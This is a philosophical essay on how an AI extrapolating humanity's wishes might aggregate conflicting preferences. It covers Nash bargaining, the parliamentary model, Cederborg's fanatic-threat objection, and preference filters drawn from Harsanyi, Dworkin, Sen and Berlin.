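Nash derived this formula from four conditions. No other available deal should be better for both parties than the chosen one. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. The units used to measure each party's utility should not affect which deal is chosen. And removing deals that the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice.

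Suppose the graziers and the tree-planters are dividing the common, and a share *w* of it goes to trees. The planters' utility is *w* and the graziers' is 1 − *w*. If they can't agree, they will fight and ruin the land, leaving both with 0. The Nash solution maximises the product of their utilities, *w*(1 − *w*), so each side gets half. Measuring the planters' utility in units 100 times smaller would multiply every product by 100, and an equal split would still win. The Nash solution therefore avoids the interpersonal comparisons that caused trouble when we added up utilities.

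An equal split may seem too generous to 20 planters facing 80 graziers. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version that raises each party's gain to the power of its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the solution maximises (1 − *w*)^0.8 × *w*^0.2, and the planters get a fifth of the land. Counting the planters as 20 separate parties with the same preferences would not change this, because their weights would still add up to 0.2.

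### What happens without a deal

In this example, each side gets what it would have had without a deal (the disagreement point), plus a share of the remaining value equal to its weight. The disagreement point can therefore matter more than the weights.

| Without a deal | Graziers' fallback | Planters' fallback | Share planted after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ruin the common | 0 | 0 | 20% |
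| Graziers use half, the rest lies idle | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| Graziers use all of it | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Planters use half, the rest lies idle | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |

If the graziers already have the whole common, the planters have nothing to offer them and get nothing, although their numbers and wishes are the same in every row.

In an ordinary negotiation, we can try to predict what would happen if talks failed. But when an AI works out an imaginary negotiation between idealised people, there may be no such fact to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same problem with imaginary bargaining between moral theories, and list several possible disagreement points, meaning outcomes if no agreement is reached. At the anti-utopia point, each party gets the worst result available to it. Under the random-dictator baseline, one participant, drawn by lot, decides everything. A third option is whatever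 would happen if nobody acted. Someone has to choose between these, much as someone had to choose the scales for adding up utilities.

The Nash solution also treats gambles oddly. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a donor called James is unsure whether to support a poverty charity or an animal charity, and is inclined to split his money. The Nash solution can support a split, but it ranks this equally with a suitably weighted lottery that gives everything to one charity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. Similarly, the planters might get a one-in-five chance of the whole common instead of a fifth of it, and they couldn't plant any trees if they lost.

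### Trading one issue for another

Bargaining helps most when people care about different things. Suppose the graziers also want to move the old temple, while the planters want to leave it where it is. The graziers care mainly about the temple and the planters mainly about the trees. The utilities below are adapted from another example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt.

| | Graziers | Planters |
|---|---|---|
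| Move the temple, graze the common | 20 | 0 |
| Move the temple, plant the common | 19 | 19 |
| Leave the temple, graze the common | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the temple, plant the common | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the islanders settle the two issues separately, each decision is all or nothing, and the disagreement point is each side's worst result. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the Nash solution gives the graziers an 80% chance of getting their way on each issue. Their expected utility is 16 and the planters' is 4. If the islanders settle both issues together, they move the temple and plant the common, and each side gets 19. The planters do nearly as well as they would if they ruled the island, even though the graziers outnumber them four to one.

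The result depends on how we divide up the decisions, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash solution. Anyone who controlled the agenda could hurt the planters by insisting on separate negotiations. The only non-arbitrary option is to settle every decision in a single negotiation. That is hopelessly impractical for a person choosing between charities, but it might be more practical for a very powerful AI that had extrapolated everyone's wishes about the whole future.

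In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining handles moral uncertainty worse than averaging the theories' verdicts on a suitable common scale. A later version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls it an open question which is better.

### A parliament for one person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliamentary model in 2006 for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, and developed it with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes it in detail. A person imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, and the person does what the parliament decides.

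In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. She gives a 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too, 10% to the view that clams also count, and 20% to the view that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed the most probable theory, she would eat the pie. The option most likely to be permissible is the linguine, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

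The delegates compromise because they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, a system called proportional chances voting. The 40 delegates who care only about human welfare could vote for pork pie, but the other options would still have a 60% chance of winning. The delegates who oppose pork would dread a 40% chance of the pie. Everyone therefore has a reason to look for a dish that nobody hates.

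A real lottery would sometimes choose an option that almost everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon realise that there was no lottery, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they expect one.

Newberry and Ord prefer not to call this system random dictatorship, because delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. But if the talks fail, each delegate votes for their own favourite, and the imagined lottery picks one of those favourites. The random-dictator baseline is therefore the disagreement point in this model. The details of the bargaining are less clear. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online project to formalise the model, calls it "under-specified".

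### From moral theories to people

Arbital applies the parliamentary model to CEV, with extrapolated people in place of moral theories. In its account, this would probably let a small minority protect animals, because activists could use much of their limited influence on this one issue.

Suppose 5% of delegates care most about preventing cruelty to animals, and the other 95% slightly prefer a cheap practice that causes it. If these activists vote alone, the majority thinks there is a 5% chance that the activists will decide everything, including matters on which the majority has strong views. The activists can offer to support the majority on those matters if it gives up the cruel practice. Both sides gain, because the majority gives up little in return for support on matters it cares about more.

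The same mechanism protects any minority whose main demand others can meet with little sacrifice. It also stops a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else. In Cederborg's example, 51% of people would mildly enjoy hurting the other 49%. Under this mechanism, the majority would face a 49% chance of losing control of the future, so they would probably drop the idea at once.

However, the majority bargains because it fears what the minority would do with power. The activists are frightening only because they might neglect things other people value. Someone who wanted everyone else to suffer would be much more frightening, and so could demand much more.

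### Cederborg's objection

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. He assumes that the AI has extrapolated everyone perfectly, so correcting factual errors won't help.

If the delegates don't reach a deal, the fanatics will vote for the maximum punishment, and the heretics' delegates must act as if those votes give that punishment a real chance of winning. The fanatics offer to vote for a lesser punishment instead if most heretics vote for it too. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, the heretics agree, because a small chance of it is worse than a near-certainty of the lesser one. The AI then counts the votes and carries out the lesser punishment because almost everyone voted for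 it, even though only the fanatics wanted it.

The fanatics had no real chance of winning, and the heretics could have ignored them if they had known that the most popular option would win. The majority's false belief that a less popular option could win leads it to listen to harmless minorities, but also to give in to the fanatics.

In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital article accepting the objection. He points out that most people's preferences may have a "negative skew", meaning that someone can use a given amount of resources to make things much worse for them than anyone could use it to make things better. Suppose 99% of people share a favourite world that is worth 1 to each of them, a world with nothing in it is worth 0, and the other 1% would impose a hell worth −100. The random-dictator baseline is then worth

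0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each member of the majority. They would therefore accept a world worth nothing to them, with all its resources devoted to the fanatics' purposes, if it kept them out of hell.

If the hostile group is half that size, the baseline is 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, and the majority would give up at most about half the value of its favourite world. In general, if a share *f* of people would impose a world worth −*H* to the rest, the majority's baseline is 1 − *f*(1 + *H*).

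| Hostile share | Worth of the hell they would impose | Majority's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 0.5% | −100 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.899 |
| 1% | −1,000 | −9.01 |

In the last row, the majority would accept even a world worth −9, which is Cederborg's lesser punishment. If the 1% were harmless, so that their rule would be worth 0 to everyone else, the majority's baseline would be 0.99, and the minority could demand at most 1% of the value of the majority's favourite world. Fanatics who threaten a hell worth −100 could demand up to 101 times as much.

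Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### How much would the fanatics get?

These baselines show the worst deal the majority would accept, but the majority might get a better one. When Yudkowsky writes that the 1% could "steal the entire future", he is describing a case where they can hold out for nearly all the gains from agreement. The Nash solution would instead divide those gains according to the parties' weights.

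Suppose the world's resources can be divided in any proportion. The fanatics value having all of them for their own harmless purposes at 1, and the majority's favourite world at 0. Some fanatics would value hell at 1, and others, who hate more strongly, would value it at 50. The table shows how much the majority values the final deal under the Nash solution with weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

| Disagreement point | Fanatics value hell at 1 | Fanatics value hell at 50 |
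|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its worst result | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| A world worth 0 to both sides | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a random-dictator baseline, the milder fanatics get only 2% of the resources. The more hateful group gets about half, because it would give up more by renouncing its chance of creating hell. If the fanatics want only to make others suffer, no harmless offer can satisfy them, and the majority may remain at −0.01.

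So a 1% minority would not necessarily take everything. But the objection is still serious, because a group can get half the world by hating the rest of humanity enough, even under a fairly moderate rule. The top row also shows that the anti-utopia point is worse than the lottery. If we assume that talks will fail in the worst way for each side, the majority will give the fanatics everything to avoid hell.

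### Perhaps such people are rare

Newberry and Ord thought their parliament would resist fanaticism, because a theory's number of delegates depends on its probability and not on how much would be at stake if it were true. Cederborg explains in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* why the danger is easier to miss with moral theories. Kira's theories disagree about pigs and clams, but none implies that another theory should suffer. It would be surprising if someone found a theory with that implication plausible. But Cederborg thinks that among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others.

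One reply is that very few people would still want this after full reflection. Most fanatics who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture may well hold false religious beliefs, or may never have imagined what such torture would be like. But the baseline depends on the severity of the harm as well as on the number of people who want it. If one person in 10,000 still held these values after full reflection, a hell worth about −10,000, which a very powerful AI might be able to create, would be enough to bring the majority's baseline down to 0.

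The skew could also be smaller than Yudkowsky's example assumes. Evolution may be the reason people find extreme suffering far worse than any pleasure is good, and future minds might be different. If the worst possible world were only as bad as the best is good, *H* would be 1, and a hostile 1% could demand at most 2% of the majority's favourite world. Both replies suggest the danger may be small, but someone would have to know that it was before building the AI.

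Another reply is to exclude the fanatics. Few people would object to leaving out someone who wanted to torture everyone else forever. But the advantage would then pass to whichever remaining person wanted to cause the most harm. The designers would need to decide how much hostility was too much, and a group that feared exclusion might fight to stop the project.

### Four possible repairs

Cederborg considers letting delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. This rules out hell, but he argues that in a large population it also rules out every other option, because anything a very powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone. For example, curing heretics' diseases makes things worse for a fanatic who can't bear to see them happy.

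Whether doing nothing makes anyone worse off depends on what we compare it with. Compared with a world where the AI never acts, it makes nobody worse off, but it doesn't improve anything either. But if everyone can veto whatever they consider a loss, a fanatic can still block a cure, and the people who are hardest to please have the most power.

We could instead drop the lottery and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. The fanatics would lose their power, but the 51% would again be free to hurt the 49%. As a compromise, we could give an option a chance in the lottery only if at least 5% of delegates voted for it. That would stop a hostile 1%, but a harmless 1% would lose its protection too, and a hostile 6% would keep its advantage.

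Starting from the status quo looks better, because nobody can use an imaginary lottery to threaten others with hell, and the majority would never accept less than it already has. In the last row of the previous table, where both sides fall back on a world worth 0, the majority keeps 99% of the value. But if the fanatics could hold out for almost all the gains from agreement, they would still leave the majority with almost nothing.

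The status quo can also be unjust. If the graziers already control the common, the planters start with nothing and may still have nothing after bargaining. Today's world also might not continue if the AI did nothing, since someone else might build another AI or a disaster might happen. The designers would still need to say which future counts as the status quo.

Dividing the world's resources equally among people before they bargain would help those who have little. Michael Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) describes a similar approach to moral uncertainty. It gives each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the theory's probability, then treats the theories as bargainers. With an equal division among people, the planters would start with a fifth of the common and could trade from there.

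But an equal division doesn't by itself solve Cederborg's problem. Suppose the value of resources is proportional to their amount. The 99% use their share to make a world worth 0.99 to them, and the fanatics use the remaining 1% to create suffering worth 0.01 × (−100) = −1. The total is −0.01, the same as under the lottery. Yudkowsky's skew is about what people can do with a given amount of resources, so it matters as much when people own shares as when they have chances of owning everything.

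Equal shares protect people only if nobody may use their share to hurt others. With that restriction, the fanatics could build themselves a palace but not a torture chamber, and the majority would keep its 0.99. This seems to me the most promising of the four repairs, but most of the protection comes from the restriction. We would still need to define harm and decide whether a fanatic may create new beings and hurt them instead.

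### Moral trade

Once people have secure shares, they can improve on them by trading. In ordinary trade, people exchange goods because their needs or tastes differ. Ord points out in *Moral Trade* that people with different moral views can also trade so that each thinks the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations.

In an example from *Moral trade*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg strongly wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul strongly wants Greg to give more to charities that fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Greg gives up some luxuries and donates 1% of his income. Both prefer this deal to no deal, though neither has changed his mind about morality.

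*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) describes each side's gain as bringing the other person's behaviour closer to one's own beliefs. These gains depend on disagreement. If Greg and Paul cared equally about animals and poverty, neither could offer a concession that mattered more to the other than to himself. A minority that will never persuade the majority can therefore still get some of what it wants, if it has something to offer in return.

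Such deals require trust. Greg has to believe that Paul will stop eating meat, and that he wasn't about to stop anyway. An AI that could predict people's behaviour might check both. But paying people to behave better gives them a reason to behave worse first. If Paul learns how much Greg cares about animals, he might start eating more meat so that Greg will pay him to stop.

### Threats

Paul would then be making a threat rather than offering a trade. He would be planning to do something he doesn't want to do for its own sake, in order to change what Greg expects without a deal. Nash (1953) extended his theory to such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. In his model, each party first commits to a threat, and the two threats determine the disagreement point.

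Suppose the graziers and planters have equal weights, and each would get 0.3 from the common without a deal. The Nash solution splits the land equally. Now suppose the graziers threaten to let their animals eat the planters' seedlings if talks fail. This would reduce the graziers' fallback to 0.2 and the planters' to 0. The Nash solution then gives the planters only 40% of the land. Carrying out the threat would hurt both groups, but the graziers gain from making it because it would hurt the planters more.

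An AI could discourage threats by setting the disagreement point at what each party would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. The graziers have no reason to let their animals into the seedlings except to gain leverage, so threatening to do so would not improve their bargaining position. An AI that had extrapolated everyone's preferences would also detect any bluffs.

But Cederborg's fanatics are sincere. They would create hell even if nobody could offer them anything to stop, so they keep their advantage under this rule. The rule could even encourage sincere hatred. If people knew that an AI would ignore bluffs but negotiate with real fanatics, a group that wanted more power could raise its children to hate everyone else. To remove the fanatics' advantage, the AI would have to refuse to act on something they would really want even after full reflection.

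## May hostile or meddling preferences be left out of the count?

A procedure could remove the fanatics' bargaining advantage by ignoring their wish to hurt others, however sincere it is. Most such filters concern external preferences, which are preferences about how other people fare or live. It is hard to design a filter that removes cruel preferences without also removing those that come from love or a sense of justice.

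Suppose four islanders have preferences about Steve that would survive full reflection. A sadist wants Steve to be in pain. Steve's mother wants him to be healthy and happy. A believer wants Steve to accept the true faith so that his soul will be saved. A neighbour wants someone to stop Steve from beating Gita. All four preferences are external, but few people would treat them alike.

### Harsanyi on malice

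Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, but he did not think every preference belonged in the sum. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), he starts from the principle of preference autonomy, that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He would count people's idealised preferences, which he calls their "true" preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

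Harsanyi's reason is that our moral obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards the sadist can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Steve. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered. An AI that followed Harsanyi would therefore ignore the sadist's wish to hurt Steve and still count his wish for medicine.

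Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. In 1961 Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others are in torment, and delights in the thought. Smart preferred this universe to an empty one, since the deluded sadist is happy and can't harm anyone. Harsanyi's argument doesn't really answer this, because it concerns helping one person to hurt another, and Smart's sadist has nobody to hurt. The disagreement matters when there is a victim, because if every preference counts, the preferences of enough spectators who each mildly enjoy watching Steve suffer would outweigh his.

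People do sometimes have such preferences. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games, such as money-burning games, in which some players make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. These experiments record ordinary choices, so we can't infer from them how much spite would survive reflection. Some of it might not be a real preference. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also sets aside "spurious" preferences, which come from compulsion or self-deception.

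Envy and resentment are harder to exclude than sadism. Suppose Gita wants Hal to have less land because he has ten times as much as she does. She may be envious, or she may think the division is unfair, and she may not be able to separate the two. Excluding resentment could leave out the preferences of the people with the most to complain about. An earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, thought we must respect only legitimate interests, but Harsanyi says that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy. Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion.

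### Dworkin on counting people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude kind external preferences as well as cruel ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argues that much of utilitarianism's appeal comes from its claim to count everyone equally, and that counting external preferences makes this claim false.

One of Dworkin's examples is a community that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 35 members want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 20 would use neither but admire athletes. If we count only what people want for themselves, the theatre wins by 45 to 35. If we also count the admirers' preferences, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and also from the preferences of people who want swimmers to do well.

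H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that this is not double counting. Each admirer has one preference and the procedure counts it once, whereas ignoring it would leave the admirer with no say. Hart is right about the counting, but Dworkin later gave a better argument, using the example of a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. A procedure based on treating everyone's preferences equally can't treat this as just another preference, because satisfying it would mean abandoning equal treatment. However, this argument excludes only preferences about how much other people should count, so it gives no reason to ignore the admirers or Steve's mother.

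*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* gives a separate argument for ignoring the mother's wish. It argues that counting informed preferences leads to multiple counting when people have pure concern for others' welfare, and that we should count happiness instead. Suppose there is one dose of medicine, which would give Steve 10 units of happiness or an orphan 12. Steve's recovery would also make his mother happier by 1, and she has a further preference for it, worth 8, that has nothing to do with her own happiness.

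| What we count | Medicine for Steve | Medicine for the orphan |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness only | 10 + 1 = 11 | 12 |
| Happiness and the mother's concern | 10 + 1 + 8 = 19 | 12 |

If we count the mother's concern, the orphan loses the medicine because nobody loves her. That seems unfair, which is a strong reason to leave the concern out. The mother might object that her wish is for Steve's sake. Harsanyi argues that parents who make sacrifices do so mainly for their children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. But Steve's recovery is already in the sum, even if we ignore her wish. A more serious problem is that if we count only happiness, we ignore the sadist's preference for Steve's pain but still count the pleasure that pain gives him.

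Dworkin did not expect anyone to filter preferences one by one, because voters and legislators can't reliably separate the motives behind them. For example, a white student may want white classmates for the sake of his own social life, but only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin instead favoured rights that protect people from decisions that external preferences would probably determine. An AI that could extrapolate people perfectly might separate motives better than a legislature can. But if the student's enjoyment of his classmates depends on his contempt for black people, there may be no part of his preference that can be counted without also counting the contempt.

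### Filtering inputs or results

Goodin (2010) explains in *Laundering preferences* why theories that judge outcomes only by utility need a filter. They don't distinguish between the utility a starving person gets from being fed and the utility a sadist gets from cruelty. Laundering preferences means cleaning them in some way before combining them, which Goodin calls an input filter. An output filter counts preferences as they are but rules out certain results, as a bill of rights does.

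An input filter that removes malice doesn't protect Steve from people who would harm him for other reasons. The islanders might want to flood his farm for a reservoir without bearing him any ill will. The 80% in Yudkowsky's example are selfish and mostly indifferent to everyone else, so removing malice would do little to restrain them. An output filter that forbids taking anyone's home would protect Steve whatever the islanders' motives, but someone would have to write the list of forbidden results.

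### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that protecting even a little personal liberty can conflict with what everyone wants. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like it even more if Prude had to.

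| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Third | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, while Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. So whichever option we choose, another one beats it.

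Sen proved more generally that no rule can do all of the following without sometimes producing a cycle:

- give an answer for every combination of rankings;
- prefer one option to another whenever everyone does;
- let at least two people each decide between one pair of options.

Prude's and Lewd's rankings make the three requirements conflict, however strong their preferences are. Measuring that strength therefore doesn't resolve the conflict, though it can sometimes avoid Arrow's theorem. Idealising their preferences helps only if it changes the rankings.

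The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If we count only what they want for themselves, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. This avoids the cycle, but both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead. So protecting liberty with such a filter may mean ignoring a unanimous preference.

Prude and Lewd could instead make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Many defenders of liberty would accept this, since people can choose to give up a right. But the deal would be awkward to enforce. Prude would rather not read the book at all, so once Lewd had promised not to read it, someone would have to check that Prude actually read it.

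### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg's filter also relies on consent. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he suggests changing the parliamentary model so that the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everyone whose preferences the AI extrapolates. The fanatics can't use their wish to punish heretics as a bargaining threat, because the AI gives that wish no weight, though it still counts their preferences about how they live.

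The second condition may also help Prude and Lewd. If Lewd got nothing in return, he would not approve of the AI counting Prude's wish that he leave the book alone. But he would approve of it as part of the deal, and so would Prude. The result therefore depends on whether the AI asks them to approve each preference separately or the whole package, much as the graziers and planters got different results by bargaining over one issue at a time or over both at once.

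### Applying the filters to Steve

The table shows how the filters treat the four wishes about Steve. Goodin's idea allows many filters, so his row assumes one that removes only preferences too perverse to deserve respect.

| | Sadist | Mother | Believer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Harsanyi | Ignored | Counts | Counts | Counts unless malicious |
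| Dworkin | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Goodin | Ignored | Counts | Probably counts | Counts |
| Cederborg | Ignored | Counts | Depends on the meaning of "well-being" | Unclear |

A kind preference can be as intrusive as a malicious one. The believer feels no ill will, so Harsanyi's filter does not exclude his wish to see Steve converted. If a million believers shared that wish, the AI might convert Steve against his will.

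Whether Cederborg's rule protects Steve depends on how we define well-being. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, converting Steve is not good for him if he would not want to convert when fully informed. But many people reject that principle. *Individual preferences and social justice*, for example, calls it "disturbing" and argues that we need a non-subjective basis for judging people's welfare. On an objective account of well-being, the believer can say that salvation is good for Steve regardless of what he wants.

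Cederborg says that any common-sense version of his rule would remove the fanatics' threat. This is right about people who think heretics deserve to suffer. An inquisitor who claims that torture will save Steve's soul is a harder case, because he thinks the suffering will help Steve. If he is mistaken about what torture does to souls, extrapolation should correct him. If he has a different idea of what makes a life go well, the designers' definition of well-being will have to exclude it.

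The neighbour's wish is difficult for a different reason, which is that it involves two people. It expresses concern for Gita's well-being but not for Steve's, and Steve would not approve of it. Cederborg's rule doesn't specify what to do when a preference passes for one person and fails for another. If it had to pass for both, every attacker could veto other people's wishes to restrain him.

A better interpretation starts with Gita's own wish not to be beaten. The AI can count this wish because it is about herself, and restraining Steve is a means of satisfying it. This also works under Dworkin's filter, which would exclude the neighbour's preference but still count Gita's. But other people could use the same reasoning to justify many intrusions on Steve as means to something they want for themselves. The islanders who wanted to flood his farm, for example, could say that their wish was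 about water.

The filters differ most when the victim's own preferences don't count. Suppose Steve is beating his dog, and the AI extrapolates only humans' preferences. Dworkin's filter excludes a neighbour's wish to stop him, and no one else's preferences represent the dog's interests. The hope expressed on Arbital that a few activists would secure protection for animals relies on this kind of external preference. Harsanyi's filter counts the activists' wishes.

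Cederborg's rule has another gap, because it covers only preferences about people whose own preferences the AI extrapolates. Suppose the sadist leaves Steve alone and asks for new artificial minds to torture. The rule as written wouldn't remove this wish, because those minds aren't among the people it protects. Harsanyi's filter, which depends on the sadist's motive regardless of who his victims are, would remove it.

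### Influence over preferences about oneself

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that a very powerful AI that takes its goals from billions of people is unsafe for an ordinary person unless that person has meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. He considers this influence necessary but not sufficient.

He reasons that such an AI would be good at getting round any restrictions on how it could treat Steve, so what the AI wants for Steve matters most to his safety. Being selfless would not protect Steve either, because an AI that wanted to hurt him could harm whatever he cared about. If billions of people jointly determine what the AI wants for Steve, his own influence is negligible.

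Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can give people this influence. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person. The group has billions of members, who all feel equally strongly about this and agree about everything else. Nobody cares about autonomy as such, or has a view on whether the AI should do what the group wants. The AI can change Dave without any side effects, so changing him would not be a means to anything else.

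An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives Dave meaningful influence over preferences about him will leave him alone, so no AI can do both. If the group wanted to leave Dave alone, the two kinds of AI might behave identically, but he would then be relying on the group's goodwill.

Cederborg thinks people miss this because they imagine that a group has a will of its own, which would object if an AI hurt its members. He compares a group and its members to a man called Gregg and his cells. Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and have all his cells destroyed. That would be terrible for the cells, but it wouldn't show that anyone had misunderstood Gregg. Unlike Gregg, a group doesn't want anything until we choose a rule for resolving its members' disagreements. Different rules produce different group wills, and we can't ask the group which is right.

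This last point weakens the argument about Dave. If a group's will depends on the rule we choose, we could choose a rule that leaves out external preferences. On Dworkin's account, for example, the other people's dislike of Dave's habit wouldn't count, and the group's will would be to leave him alone. Cederborg rules this out by stipulating that everyone agrees that the group's will is to stop the knuckle-cracking. He therefore shows that an AI can't give Dave this influence if it follows a group's will that includes other people's unfiltered wishes about him. This still applies to many proposals, including the voting rules that let 51% of people hurt the rest.

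Cederborg's own rule may not give Dave the influence Cederborg thinks necessary. Suppose everyone else wants Dave to stop because they think he would be better off. Their wish then counts as concern for his well-being, so the AI takes it into account even if Dave objects, and billions of people outweigh him. Relying only on Dave's approval would prevent this. But a newborn has no settled views, so under that rule the AI might have to ignore the parents' wish to keep their baby healthy.

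It is also unclear whether Steve needs influence to be safe. If the AI had a firm commitment not to harm anyone, he could be protected even if his preferences were left out of the count. Cederborg could reply that Steve would then depend on someone else's definition of harm, and that a clever AI might find a way round it. That is a good reason to want influence as well as protection, but an error in how the AI works out what Steve would approve of could be just as dangerous.

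### Whose morality does the filter impose?

Anyone who filters preferences has to decide what counts as malice, perversity or well-being. Heath (1988) argues that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own basic ethical principles, and would threaten personal liberty. Heath objects to setting aside irrational choices, but a similar worry applies to excluding preferences that survive full reflection. A sadist whose preference survives reflection hasn't made a mistake that a better-informed version of himself would correct, so he can fairly say that the designers are ignoring him because they disapprove of what he wants.

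However, leaving out the filter is also a moral choice, because the programmer is deciding that other people's enjoyment can justify Steve's suffering. An AI that adds up all preferences treats the sadist's wish as a reason to hurt Steve, even if other reasons outweigh it. Smart might accept that, but Harsanyi wouldn't, and the designers have to side with one of them.

This shows that no option is neutral, but not that the designers' favourite filter is right. They still have to compare the likely mistakes. If they wrongly ignore the mother's wish, Steve's own wish to be healthy still counts, but if they wrongly include the sadist's wish, Steve may be tortured. This comparison favours excluding clearly cruel wishes even when the designers are unsure of their moral theory. It gives much less support to a broad filter like Dworkin's, which could mean that nobody's concern for a dog or a baby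 counts.

Cederborg defends his rule by asking what an ordinary person in Steve's position would want, without claiming that the rule is morally correct. He accepts that a man who hates everyone would not mind the advantage the parliamentary model gives to hostile people, and says this advantage is not bad in any "objective" sense. Under the rule, Steve loses some power over other people's lives, and they lose the same power over his. Most people would gain from this exchange, because billions of others could have enormous influence over one person, who has very little influence over them. People who disagree deeply about morality could therefore accept the rule for the same selfish reason.

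The believer may still refuse. He would gladly give up his own protection to have everyone's soul saved, so the exchange offers him nothing he values. If the designers adopt the rule anyway and define well-being so that his wish doesn't count, he will spend his life among people he believes are damned, knowing that the AI could have saved them.

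## What is owed to a person whose considered values lose?

The believer who wants everyone converted could lose in two ways. The AI might work out that he would drop his wish if he knew more, or that he would keep it but other people's wishes outweigh it. Anyone who overrules a protesting person has a motive to prefer the first explanation, because it lets them claim to be on that person's side.

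### Berlin and the "real" self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1959) described how people can come to use this claim to excuse almost anything. He distinguished negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to having many open doors and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons.

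People speak of being their own masters, which sounds harmless, and also of being slaves to their passions. This suggests that each person has a higher self that should be in charge and a lower self that needs discipline. Others can exploit this idea in stages. Suppose Fred is ill and refuses medicine.

1. Fred's neighbours say that he would take the medicine if he understood his illness. Berlin accepts that such a claim sometimes justifies coercion, for example in the name of public health.
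2. They say that they know better than Fred what he needs. Berlin thinks this shows, at most, that Fred would not resist if he were as rational and wise as they are.
3. They say that Fred already wants the medicine, because his real self wants it, whatever he says or does. On this view they aren't coercing him at all.

Berlin calls the third stage a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what Fred would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. The neighbours can then bully or even torture Fred on behalf of his real self, and dismiss his protests as coming from the wrong self. Berlin also describes people who identified the real self with a tribe, a church or a state, and then said that forcing a reluctant member to obey the group made that member free.

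CEV includes both an improved self for each person and a single wish for humankind. Yudkowsky guards against the abuse by claiming no moral authority for a CEV, and between human beings he accepts "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" as a final answer. But he bases that rule on human faults, and Berlin's objection would still apply to an AI without them, because even a perfect prediction of what Fred would choose is not a choice Fred has made.

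### Does hypothetical consent bind anyone?

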